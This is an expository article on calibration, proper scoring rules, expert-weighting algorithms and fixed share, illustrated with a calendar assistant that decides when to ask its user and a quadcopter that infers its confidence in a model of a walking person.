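# How a learning agent can judge its own model of a user: calibration, self-trust and proper scoring rules

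## What it means for an agent to trust its model of a user

A user model is the part of an agent that gives probabilities for what a particular person will do, choose or approve. A streaming service uses one to rank films for a subscriber, and a household robot uses one to estimate which cupboard its owner is walking towards. The agent must also decide how much to rely on this model, and self-trust is the degree of that reliance. Weather forecasters and statisticians developed most of the mathematics for computing it before such agents existed, while looking for fair ways to grade statements such as "70% chance of rain". Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, applies the same mathematics to AI systems, on the grounds that the numbers predictive models produce often misstate the real uncertainty and so cannot be treated as probabilities.

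Suppose a calendar assistant computes the probability that its user will accept each invitation she receives. It gives 0.9 to the weekly budget review, because she nearly always goes, and accepts for her. It gives 0.6 to a 7 p.m. call with a supplier she has never met, and makes a query, which means it hands the decision back to her. Suppose also that she corrects every wrong answer the assistant gives in her name, so it learns what she wanted in both cases.

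### Three meanings of self-trust

People who say that such an assistant "trusts its model" may be referring to the loss it expects. A prediction loss measures how bad a probability forecast was, given the outcome. Before the outcome is known, an agent can compute the loss it should expect if its forecast is the true probability. Under squared error, the most common of the losses defined below, this self-estimated loss is p(1 − p) for a forecast of p. It is 0.09 for the budget review and 0.24 for the supplier call. The maximum is 0.25, at a forecast of one half.

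Trust may also mean a trust weight, which is how much the agent relies on one model as a share of its reliance on all of them. The assistant might have one model built from this user's own history and another built from her colleagues' habits. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the two models forecast 0.9 and 0.5, the combined forecast is 0.78. Because a trust weight is always relative to the other models, a poor model gets most of the weight if the others are worse.

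The remaining meaning is readiness to act without asking, which depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a wrong answer takes the user ten minutes of apologies and rebooking, and a query takes two minutes of her attention. At a forecast of 0.9 that she would accept, accepting without asking loses her one minute on average, which is less than a query takes. At 0.6 it loses her four, so the assistant should ask. It should accept without asking above 0.8, decline without asking below 0.2, and ask in between. Wu treats people's reliance on AI advice in much the same way, defining the appropriate level as the one that gives a rational decision-maker the highest expected payoff. The assistant has to make the same calculation about relying on its own forecasts.

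A model can easily rate high on one of the three and low on another. If the user settles her Friday invitations by tossing a coin, the best possible model forecasts 0.5 for each of them. Its self-estimated loss is as high as it can be, yet it should get nearly all the weight, since no rival can do better in the long run. If a wrong answer on a Friday wastes only three minutes, the assistant should even act without asking, which wastes a minute and a half on average. A model that forecasts 0.99 for everything has a tiny self-estimated loss and acts every time, but after a few weeks of declined invitations it should get almost no weight. Its self-estimated loss was low because it was computed from the model's own forecasts, and only the outcomes could correct it.

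### Losses, and what makes one proper

The assistant reports a probability q that the user will accept, and the outcome x is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she declines. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists three losses for this situation.

| Loss | Formula | q = 0.7, she accepts | q = 0.7, she declines | q = 0.99, she declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (Brier score) | (q − x)² | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
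| Logarithmic loss | −ln q if x = 1; −ln(1 − q) if x = 0 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 4.61 |
| Absolute error | distance between q and x | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The first of these goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who wanted to grade weather forecasts in a way that gave the forecaster no reason to hedge. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy asked how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his actual probabilities, as McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage published a general account of the rules that give forecasters a reason to do so.

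The property they were after is propriety. Suppose the assistant's belief is p and its report is q. By its own belief, the expected loss of the report is

L(q; p) = p × (loss if she accepts) + (1 − p) × (loss if she declines).

A loss is a proper scoring rule if, for every p, reporting q = p minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definitions with the sign reversed, treating scores as rewards to maximise.

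For squared error the proof takes three lines:

L(q; p) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term does not depend on the report. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so squared error is strictly proper. If an assistant's probability is 0.7 and it reports 0.7, its expected loss is 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead raises the expected loss by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, to 0.25.

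A learning agent seldom has a motive to misreport, so the same algebra is more useful to it as a measure of its model's error. Let p be the rate at which the user really accepts invitations of some kind, and let q be the rate the model predicts. Then (q − p)² is the average loss added by the model's error. *Proper Scoring Rules* considers two forecasters who face a long run of independent events, one believing the true probability and the other not. Under any strictly proper rule, the first ends up with the lower loss, which is why such losses can serve as evidence about a user model.

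Absolute error fails the test because its expected value, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p), is linear in q. When p is above one half, the expected error falls as q rises and is lowest at q = 1. An assistant that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1, so any measure of trust computed from absolute error also rewards exaggeration.

Counting wrong guesses is a milder case. Gneiting and Raftery classify this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. If a user accepts 70% of a set of invitations, a model that reports 0.7 for each will guess "accepts" and be wrong 30% of the time, but so will one that reports 0.51 or 0.99. The count neither rewards nor penalises exaggeration, yet an assistant needs to distinguish these reports to decide when to query.

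Logarithmic loss is strictly proper, like squared error, but it charges differently for the same mistake. The extra expected loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If an agent believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, its expected logarithmic loss rises by about 0.15. As the report approaches 1, this extra loss grows without limit, whereas the extra squared error never exceeds 0.09. If the agent forecasts a 100% chance that the user will accept an invitation and the user declines, the logarithmic loss is infinite, and no later record can make up for it. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online text on forecasting, calls the logarithmic rule's greater sensitivity to small probabilities either good or bad, depending on what one wants to reward.

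There are infinitely many other proper rules, and they can all be constructed in the same way, from a curve showing the expected loss of an honest report at each belief p. For squared error this curve is the arch p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends. The tangent to the arch at the point q gives, by its height at p, the expected loss of reporting q while believing p. The gap between tangent and arch is the penalty for reporting q instead of p, here (q − p)². Any arch that bends downwards everywhere gives a strictly proper loss in this way. McCarthy and Savage found the result for a finite list of outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's version, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it in a broader and simpler form. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) draws the same picture, with the forecaster's loss as the gap between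 the curve and its tangent at the outcome that occurred. The arch is the self-estimated loss, so choosing a proper loss also determines how much doubt the agent should register at each forecast.

One way to choose among scoring rules, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to the statistician Mark Schervish, is to consider the decisions that the forecasts serve. Suppose the assistant must accept or decline a meeting without asking the user, and that wrongly accepting incurs a loss of t while wrongly declining incurs a loss of 1 − t. It should then accept whenever its forecast probability that she wants the meeting is above t. If t is unknown and all values between 0 and 1 are treated as equally likely, the loss can be averaged over t. When the user wanted the meeting, a forecast of q leads to a wrong refusal for every t above q, for an average loss of (1 − q)²/2. When she did not want it, the average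 loss is q²/2. Both are half the squared error. Weighting each t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasizes values near 0 and 1, gives logarithmic loss instead. Squared error therefore suits an assistant whose decisions could depend on any probability threshold, and logarithmic loss is more useful when it matters a lot whether a forecast of 99% should have been 95%.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

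A user model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability happen. Wu describes a calibrated predictor as one whose outputs people can rely on as probabilities. The assistant's rule for queries depends on this, since a threshold of 0.8 makes no sense if events given a probability of 0.8 happen only 60% of the time.

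But a forecaster can be calibrated with almost no information. Suppose the user receives ten invitations, five for daytime meetings and five for evening ones, and accepts four of the daytime meetings and two of the evening ones. An assistant that gives each invitation a 0.6 probability of acceptance is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish one invitation from another, and under the penalties above it would query her about all ten. Meteorologists are familiar with forecasts of this kind, which always give the long-run average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery say such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, the concentration of forecasts on definite answers. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as calibration allows.

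An assistant that states 0.8 for the daytime meetings and 0.4 for the evening ones has perfect calibration too, and is more useful. A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, puts numbers on the difference. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in its group. Despite the name, zero is the best value. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency, so it is large when the forecasts separate the invitations she accepts from those she declines. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and does not depend on the forecasts.

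| Forecasts for the ten invitations | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Self-estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every invitation | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 for daytime, 0.4 for evening | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 for daytime, 0.2 for evening | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 for the six she accepts, 0.4 for the four she declines | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

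The forecasts in the third row distinguish day from evening but overstate the difference by twenty points in each group. This error cancels the gain from distinguishing them, so the assistant scores no better than the one that ignores the time of day. The forecasts in the last row separate her answers perfectly and have the lowest loss of the four, even though they are far too underconfident. So neither calibration nor a good Brier score guarantees the other.

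The last column concerns the first meaning of self-trust. In the two calibrated rows, the self-estimated loss matches the actual loss. The exaggerating assistant estimates its loss at 0.08 but incurs 0.24. It cannot detect this gap from its forecasts alone, least of all if it is certain of its own calibration.

Brier's paper includes two sets of real rain forecasts. In the first, a set of ten, it rained three times. The forecasters scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 for a constant forecast of 0.3, because they could tell wet days from dry ones. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice those of the modern formula.) In the second, a series of 85, rain followed only half of the forecasts that gave it a probability of 80% or more, and 7% of those that gave it less than 20%. Rain was more frequent after the higher forecasts, but those forecasts were too high. Rescaling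 the probabilities would correct this, and Brier recommended it. Rescaling can't help a forecaster who always quotes the average, because those forecasts don't distinguish one day from another.

The uncertainty term also makes it misleading to compare the raw losses of assistants that serve different people. An erratic user gives her assistant higher losses than a user with fixed habits does, even when the two models are equally good. Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparison only over exactly the same set of situations. Meteorologists instead use skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast. The assistant in the second row of the table cuts the loss of the base-rate forecast from 0.24 to 0.20, a skill of about 17%. However, skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying loss is proper. Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score the gain from hedging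 becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but an assistant with ten invitations on file has too few for this result to apply.

All these sums require a finished record, which a working assistant does not have. It receives losses one at a time, from a user whose habits may change, while it is already choosing between models and deciding whether to interrupt her. It needs to know how much each new loss should change its trust in a model, and which loss function to use. Absolute error would reward the assistant for overstating its confidence, and a count of wrong guesses would not reveal the overstatement.

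## An assistant that weighs several models of its user by their losses

An assistant that has several models of its user can use their losses to decide how much to trust each one. This problem is called prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" is any source of forecasts. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, trace it to the late 1980s. In the usual method, exponential weights, the assistant cuts each model's weight after every outcome, with larger cuts for worse forecasts.

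### The update, step by step

The models start with weights that add up to 1. For each invitation:

1. Every model gives a probability that the user will accept.
2. The assistant combines these into one forecast, in the simplest version by averaging them with the trust weights.
3. The user answers, and each model incurs a loss.
4. The assistant multiplies each model's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η (eta), the learning rate, is a positive number.
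5. It divides every weight by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

In this example, the two models from the previous section are the history model, with a weight of 0.7 and a forecast of 0.9, and the colleagues' model, with a weight of 0.3 and a forecast of 0.5. The loss is squared error and η is 1. If she accepts, the losses are 0.01 and 0.25, so step 4 changes the weights to 0.693 and 0.234, and step 5 changes those to 0.75 and 0.25. If she declines, the losses are 0.81 and 0.25, and the history model's weight falls to 0.57. With η at 2, the history model's weight would be 0.79 if she accepts and 0.43 if she declines.

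Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so after any number of invitations a model's weight is proportional to its starting weight times exp(−η × its total loss). The assistant therefore reaches the same weights whether it processes a week's answers one at a time or all together.

### When the update is Bayes' rule

With logarithmic loss and η = 1, the multiplier in step 4 is exp(ln q) = q when the user accepts, and 1 − q when she declines. Step 4 therefore multiplies each weight by the probability that its model gave to what she did. This is Bayes' rule, with the starting weights as prior probabilities. If she accepts, the two weights become 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and dividing by their sum, 0.78, gives the history model a weight of 0.81. If she declines, the history model's weight is 0.32. The sum in step 5 is also the probability that the combined forecast gave to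 what happened. Under this reading, a trust weight is the probability that a model describes the user correctly, provided that one of them does.

Other losses give what statisticians call a generalised posterior. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) defend it as a rational way to update beliefs about which model has the lowest expected loss, a question that makes sense even if every model is wrong. They require that processing the data in two batches give the same weights as processing it all at once, and from this they derive the exponential form. They recover Bayes' rule when the loss is logarithmic and one of the models is true.

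McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, accept the formula but not the description of its result as a belief. They show that the weights match a Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, give or take a scale factor and a term that is the same for every model. Squared error over the whole range of forecasts does not meet this condition at any η. In their account the weights are then a decision about how to spread reliance. The assistant picks the weights that minimise

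(average loss of the models under those weights) + (1/η) × (divergence from the starting weights),

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the previous section. Without the second term, the best choice would be to put all the weight on whichever model has the lowest loss so far. The learning rate determines how readily the assistant abandons its starting weights, and for losses other than the logarithmic one, probability theory does not supply its value. A weight of 0.9 under squared error is therefore not a 90% chance that the model is right, since a different η would have produced a different number from the same record.

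### How absolute error moves trust to the wrong model

The loss function determines which model the assistant comes to trust, and the learning rate η affects how quickly. Suppose the user accepts 70% of her invitations, in no predictable order. Model A always forecasts a 0.7 chance of acceptance, which is correct, and model B always forecasts 0.99. The models start with equal weights, η is 1, and the assistant sees a typical run of 100 invitations, with 70 acceptances and 30 refusals.

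| Loss | A, per invitation | B, per invitation | Odds after 100 invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.42 | 0.304 | about 100,000 to 1 for B |
| Squared error | 0.21 | 0.294 | about 4,500 to 1 for A |
| Logarithmic loss | 0.61 | 1.39 | about 6 × 10³³ to 1 for A |

The odds are exp(100 × the difference in loss). For absolute error the difference is 0.116, and exp(11.6) is about 109,000.

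B's absolute error is 0.29 smaller than A's each time the user accepts and 0.29 larger each time she declines. She accepts 40 more times than she declines, so B's total error is 40 × 0.29 = 11.6 lower than A's. A model that forecast 1.0 would have an even lower total. Under squared error, B's loss is only 0.09 smaller than A's on each acceptance but 0.49 larger on each refusal, so B's total is higher than A's.

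The mistake would waste the user's time. Because the assistant puts nearly all its trust in B, its combined forecast is close to 0.99, well above the 0.8 threshold at which it accepts without asking. It would be wrong on 30 out of 100 invitations, and each error would take up ten minutes of her time, or five hours in total. If it trusted A instead, it would forecast 0.7 and ask her about every invitation, which would take three hours and twenty minutes.

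The mistake is the choice of absolute error, an improper loss under which a correct model can lose to an overconfident one. The weighting algorithm works correctly, since B does have the lower total loss. More data or a different learning rate would not help, because under absolute error a longer record strengthens B's lead and a lower η only delays it.

### What the weighting guarantees

With a suitable loss, exponential weights also come with a guarantee about the assistant's own forecasts. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the model that turns out best. For a large class of losses there is a forecasting rule that keeps the regret at or below

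ln N / η

for N models with equal starting weights, however long the record is. The guarantee holds for any sequence of answers, even one that the user chose in order to embarrass the assistant.

The proof is short for logarithmic loss. The combined forecasts give the whole record of answers a probability equal to the average of the N models' probabilities for it. This average is at least 1/N of the largest one. Total loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the whole record, so the assistant's total loss exceeds the best model's by at most ln N. For two models that is about 0.69, the loss from a single forecast of one half.

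Other losses need a condition called mixability. A loss is mixable at a given η if, for any weights and any forecasts, some single forecast satisfies

loss of the forecast ≤ −(1/η) × ln(weighted average of exp(−η × each model's loss))

whichever way the user answers. Summing this inequality over all invitations gives the bound, by the same argument as before. A larger η gives a tighter bound, so the question is how large η can be. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, work out the answer for the three losses used here.

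| Loss and way of combining | Largest η | Regret bound, 2 models | Regret bound, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, weighted average | 1 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Squared, aggregating forecast | 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Squared, weighted average | 1/2 | 1.39 | 4.61 |
| Absolute, weighted average | none | 5.9 after 100 invitations, and growing | 10.7 after 100 invitations, and growing |

Under squared error the weighted average is not the best way to combine forecasts. The aggregating forecast, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk introduced, works out how well the models would do under each answer. Let S₁ be the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) if the user accepts, and S₀ the same quantity if she declines. The forecast is

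1/2 + (1/(2η)) × ln(S₁/S₀),

cut off at 0 and 1. For the two models with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and forecasts 0.9 and 0.5, setting η to 2 gives 0.75, against 0.78 for the weighted average. The small difference in forecasts cuts the guaranteed regret by a factor of four.

Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice*, derive the same limits from the shape of the loss and prove that no algorithm can do better when there are many models and many rounds. For squared error they compute the ratio 2q(1 − q). Its largest value is 1/2, and the largest η is the reciprocal of that, 2. For a proper loss, this ratio compares how sharply the loss's arch from the previous section bends at q with how sharply the arch for logarithmic loss bends there.

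Vovk and Zhdanov extended the result to squared error with any number of outcomes and showed that the bound is exact for any number of models. (Their loss adds up the errors for all outcomes, as Brier's did, so η = 1 in their paper corresponds to η = 2 here.) They tested the algorithm on bookmakers' odds, converted to probabilities, from eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and from four bookmakers for 10,087 tennis matches. The algorithm's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker throughout, even though the best bookmaker kept changing in the football data and one of the eight was clearly worse than the rest. With a plain weighted average, the largest shortfall relative to the best bookmaker in the tennis data was about twice as large and broke the optimal bound. The results looked the same when the algorithm did not update its weights during simultaneous matches,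 which is encouraging for a calendar assistant because it often has several invitations waiting for an answer.

Absolute error has no such bound. Suppose the user tosses a fair coin for every invitation, and the assistant has N models that guess 0 or 1 at random. Any forecast has an expected absolute error of 0.5, so the assistant's total error after n invitations will be about n/2. The luckiest of the N models will beat that by roughly √((n/2) ln N), and the assistant cannot know in advance which one that will be. Under squared error, a random guesser has an expected loss of 0.5 per invitation and a steady forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so a random guesser is seldom lucky enough to beat the steady forecast.

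A mixable loss can still reward exaggeration. Haussler and colleagues give the example of the Hellinger loss, which for a forecast q is 1 − √q if the user accepts and 1 − √(1 − q) if she declines. Its regret bound is a constant, (ln N)/√2, but the best report for someone who believes 0.7 is about 0.84. A model that forecasts 0.84 would therefore slowly gain weight at the expense of one that correctly forecasts 0.7. Mixability ensures that the assistant does nearly as well as the model with the lowest loss, but the loss must also be proper to ensure that this model is the most accurate one.

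### Choosing between logarithmic and squared loss

Logarithmic and squared loss are both proper and mixable, and they differ most in how they treat a confident error. Under logarithmic loss, a single answer can shrink a model's weight by any factor. Suppose one model forecasts a 0.999 probability that the user will accept the weekly budget review, another forecasts 0.9, and the user declines by mistake. The odds between the models shift by a factor of 100 against the more confident one, and reversing the shift takes about 44 acceptances. If the model had forecast exactly 1, its weight would have fallen to zero permanently.

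Under squared error with η = 2, the same slip moves the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and about 19 acceptances reverse it. No single answer can shift the odds between two models by more than a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, so squared error is safer when the record of answers contains mistakes.

The tolerance becomes a weakness when the assistant has to distinguish between very high probabilities. Suppose the user accepts 99% of a certain kind of invitation, and one model forecasts 0.99 and the other 0.999. To reach odds of ten to one in favour of the correct model, the assistant needs about 160 invitations on average with logarithmic loss and about 14,000 with squared error. Squared error would be far too slow for an assistant that is allowed to commit its user to a contract only when it is at least 99.5% sure.

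Logarithmic loss and squared error also differ when the user has more than two possible answers. Logarithmic loss is local: it depends only on the probability of the answer she actually gave. Suppose she can accept, decline or propose another time. One model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, another gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and she accepts. Both models have a logarithmic loss of 0.51, so their relative weights do not change. Squared error, summed over the three answers, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.32 for the second, so it shifts weight towards the first because of the probabilities they gave to answers she did not choose. An assistant whose weights are meant to be Bayesian probabilities needs a local loss. With only two answers this difference disappears, since the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

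### A user who changes her habits

The regret bound compares the assistant with the best single model over the whole record, which is a weak standard if the user changes. Suppose that after the first 100 invitations she moves to a new job and starts accepting 99% of invitations, so that B is now the correct model. Under logarithmic loss, the odds at that point are about 6 × 10³³ to 1 in favour of A. The natural logarithm of these odds then falls by an average of 0.31 per invitation, so the two models reach even odds only after about 250 more invitations.

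Fixed share is a small change to the update that prevents this. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) credits it to Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth, who first considered the case in which the best model may change over time. After step 5, the assistant takes a fraction α of all the weight and divides it equally among the N models:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight after step 5 + α/N.

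(*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) notes that in Herbster and Warmuth's original version, the share taken from each model goes only to the others.) With two models and α = 0.02, no weight can fall below 0.01. Even if B starts at 0.01, ten acceptances in a row are enough to give it the larger weight.

Fixed share also has a Bayesian interpretation. The assistant considers every possible sequence of models, such as A for the first 100 invitations and B from then on, instead of asking which single model is correct. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes fixed share as exponential weighting over all these sequences, with a special prior. This prior describes a user whose model has a probability α of being drawn afresh from the list before each invitation. Two models form 2²⁰⁰ sequences over 200 invitations,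 but the assistant only has to store two weights. When α is zero, fixed share is the same as the ordinary Bayesian update.

For logarithmic loss, the regret against any one sequence is at most the negative logarithm of its prior probability. If the sequence contains m switches in n invitations, this is no more than

ln N + m × ln(N/α) + (n − m − 1) × ln(1/(1 − α)).

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi recommend setting α to m/(n − 1), the frequency of switches. For the user who changes jobs once in 200 invitations, α is about 0.005 and the bound is 7.7. The sequence that switches from A to B has an expected total loss of about 67, so fixed share should lose 75 or less. The ordinary update would still rely on A at the end and lose about 98.

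This protection can mislead the assistant when the user has not changed. Someone who accepts 70% of the time will occasionally accept ten times in a row, and each such run would shift trust to B for a while. A higher α makes these false alarms more frequent, and a lower one slows the response to a real change. The assistant has to choose α from some idea of how often people change their habits, and it can't learn much about that frequency from its models' losses over a short record.

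Some users also go back to old habits, for example at the end of every school holiday. Fixed share gives a model that described the user well last term the same small share as one that never has. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* uses a more general update that allows unequal shares. Its bounds are better than those of fixed share when a few models keep returning, under mild conditions on the number of models.

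### Trust relative to the other models

These guarantees are of little use if all the models are bad. Haussler and colleagues state explicitly that the algorithm may incur a large loss if none of its experts is good. The assistant can't detect this from the trust weights, because they only measure how much it trusts each model relative to the others.

Suppose the assistant has one model that forecasts 0.9 for every invitation and another that forecasts 0.99, and the user accepts half of them. This is misspecification, because none of the assistant's models describes the user correctly. The expected logarithmic losses are 1.20 and 2.31 per invitation. After ten invitations, five of them accepted, the 0.9 model leads by about 62,000 to 1 and has nearly all the weight, even though a constant forecast of one half would have a lower loss, 0.69. Because 0.9 is above its threshold, the assistant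 accepts every invitation without asking, which wastes five minutes on average, whereas asking would have taken two. More data would bring the weight of the 0.9 model still closer to 1 without improving its forecasts.

The Bayesian interpretation also fails here. Bissiri and colleagues cite the objection that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to a list of models while knowing that none of them is correct. Their own interpretation still holds, because it takes the weights to be about which model has the lowest expected loss, and the 0.9 model does have the lower loss of the two. But the weights don't show how low that loss is, which an assistant needs to know when deciding whether to act.

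The assistant can find this out from the sum in step 5, which the update discards. Under logarithmic loss, this sum is the probability that the combined forecast gave to the user's answer, so a record of the sums shows how well the whole set of models is doing. The sum has no such meaning for other losses. McAlinn and Takanashi point out that adding the same amount to every model's loss rescales the sum without changing the weights, so the sum cannot count as evidence for or against the set. They recommend comparing predictions under a proper scoring rule instead. In the example, an average logarithmic loss of 1.20 is clearly worse than the 0.69 from always forecasting one half, and far above the 0.33 expected if the 0.9 model were correct.

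The assistant could also include a fallback model that always forecasts one half, which would outweigh the 0.9 model by about 165 to 1 within ten average invitations. Asking the user whenever the leading models disagree would help less here, since both of the original models are confident that she will accept.

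## Robots that lower their confidence when a person departs from the model

Robots that move among people plan their paths around forecasts of where someone will walk, and a confident wrong forecast can cause a collision. They therefore need a safeguard similar to the calendar assistant's fallback model. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a robot many versions of one model, with predictions ranging from very sharp to almost flat. The robot relies most on the versions that have predicted the person best so far.

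### One number for confidence in a model

The robot is a small quadcopter that crosses a room while someone walks through it. Its model gives a value Q to each step the walker could take. In the simplest case, the robot assumes that the walker wants to reach a known spot by the shortest route, and Q is minus the length of the shortest route there that starts with that step. A step that adds half a metre to the route therefore has a Q 0.5 lower than a step straight towards the spot.

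The model turns these values into probabilities:

P(step) = exp(β × Q(step)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all the steps she could take.

This is the Boltzmann model, which cognitive scientists use for people who usually but not always choose the best option. When β (beta) is 0, every step is equally likely. As β grows, probability concentrates on the highest-value step. At β = 10, the half-metre detour is about 150 times less likely than the direct step, and at β = 0.05 the two are almost equally likely.

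Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of confidence in the robot's model of a person. Researchers had usually called it the rationality coefficient and read a low value as a sign that the person acts at random. But someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, and her steps look irrational only under a model that omits the spill. As a confidence parameter, β sharpens or flattens the predictions according to how well Q has explained her steps so far. The robot has to keep estimating β because a model that fits her well at one moment may fit her badly the next.

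### How one swerve changes the estimate

The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and uses a Bayes filter, which updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step. This filter is the weighting algorithm of the previous section with logarithmic loss and η = 1, except that the competing models differ only in sharpness.

Suppose the walker can go straight (Q = 0) or swerve (Q = −1), and β is equally likely to be 0 or 3. At β = 3 she swerves with probability exp(−3)/(1 + exp(−3)), which is 0.047, and goes straight with probability 0.953. At β = 0 she does each with probability 0.5.

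| Her step | Logarithmic loss at β = 3 | Logarithmic loss at β = 0 | Odds of β = 3 | Probability of β = 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.05 | 0.69 | multiplied by 1.9 | 66% |
| Swerve | 3.05 | 0.69 | divided by 10.5 | 9% |

The odds change by a factor equal to the exponential of the difference in loss. For a swerve, the difference is 3.05 − 0.69 = 2.36, so the odds change by a factor of about 10.5. For a straight step the difference is 0.64, so it takes four straight steps to make up for one swerve. This caution did not have to be programmed into the filter, because the version with β = 3 gains at most 0.69 per step on the flat one when it is right and loses much more when it is confidently wrong.

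The same holds for any set of steps. The logarithmic loss of a step is ln(sum of exp(β × Q)) − β × Q(step), and its slope in β is

(average Q that the model expects at this β) − Q(step).

A slightly higher β therefore gives a lower loss exactly when her step was better, by the robot's own values, than the model predicted. Over a long record, the best β makes the predicted average value of her steps match the actual average. For someone who swerves on one step in five, the best β is ln 4, or about 1.4, which gives a swerve a probability of 0.2. The filter thus rescales the model's probabilities as it runs, much as Brier recommended for rain forecasts that were too high.

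The example also shows why two values of β are too few. If the robot can choose only between 0 and 3, and a person swerves on 20% of her steps, the robot will gradually become almost certain that β = 3, even though that value predicts swerves on only 5% of steps. Rescaling with a non-negative β also can't make a swerve more likely than a straight step, so if she swerves on 70% of her steps, the robot's best forecast is 50%.

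After 100 steps in a straight line, 28 swerves in a row would be needed to bring the odds back to even, so Fisac and colleagues add a step that works like the fixed-share update. With a share of 2%, two swerves in a row cut the probability of β = 3 to about 29%, however long she has been walking straight.

The calendar assistant could treat its own forecasts this way. If its model forecasts a 0.9 chance that the user will accept each invitation, it can raise 0.9 and 0.1 to the power β and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives 0.9 at β = 1, 0.75 at β = 0.5 and 0.5 at β = 0. Suppose it starts with β = 1 and β = 0 equally likely. Its combined forecast is 0.7, which is below the threshold for accepting without asking, so it asks the user. After the user accepts two invitations, the forecast rises to 0.81, just above the threshold. If the user then refuses one, the forecast falls to 0.66, and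 the user must accept three more before the assistant can accept without asking.

### From confidence to distance

The quadcopter predicts several steps ahead by applying the step probabilities repeatedly, starting from each position she might have reached. A high β produces a narrow band of likely positions along the route to her goal, and a low β spreads them out in all directions. The quadcopter averages the predictions for each value of β, weighted by how probable it considers that value. In the example, it puts the chance of a swerve on the next step at 27% at the start, 20% after a straight step and 46% after a swerve.

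The drone must stay out of a 30-centimetre square centred on the walker. The planner enlarges this square by the greatest distance that the drone can stray from its planned path, which the FaSTrack method calculates in advance. For each point on a possible path, the planner adds up the probability that the walker will be close enough for a collision, and it rejects the point if the total exceeds 1%. A path through the place where she might swerve would therefore fail at β = 3, which gives the swerve a probability of 5%, but pass at β = 5, which gives it 0.7%. The margin has to widen early because the drone flies at no more than 0.25 metres per second, while she walks at about 1 metre per second.

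Fisac and colleagues call the result a probabilistic safety certificate. The certificate depends on the forecast being right. It also uses an optimistic approximation, in which the planner treats the risk at a path's most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path. They accept this approximation because the robot replans continuously and can react when the estimated risk rises.

### Comparison with robots of fixed confidence

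The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three situations. They then replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own goal. The quadcopter either inferred β or used a fixed value of 0.05 (low confidence) or 10 (high confidence). They measured how close the quadcopter came to the walker and how long its flight took.

| Situation | Smallest distance to the walker | Flight time |
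|---|---|---|
| Direct walk to a goal the robot knows | similar for all three | similar for all three |
| Detour around a coffee spill the robot doesn't know about | largest with inferred β | shortest with inferred β |
| Walk to two known goals and then an unknown one | similar for all three | several seconds shorter with inferred β |

With a good model, inferring β did no harm. In the coffee-spill case, inferring β made the flight both safer and faster, though safety and speed usually conflict. The high-confidence drone held its course and came dangerously close to the walker. The low-confidence drone made large detours and still came closer to the walker than the drone that inferred β.

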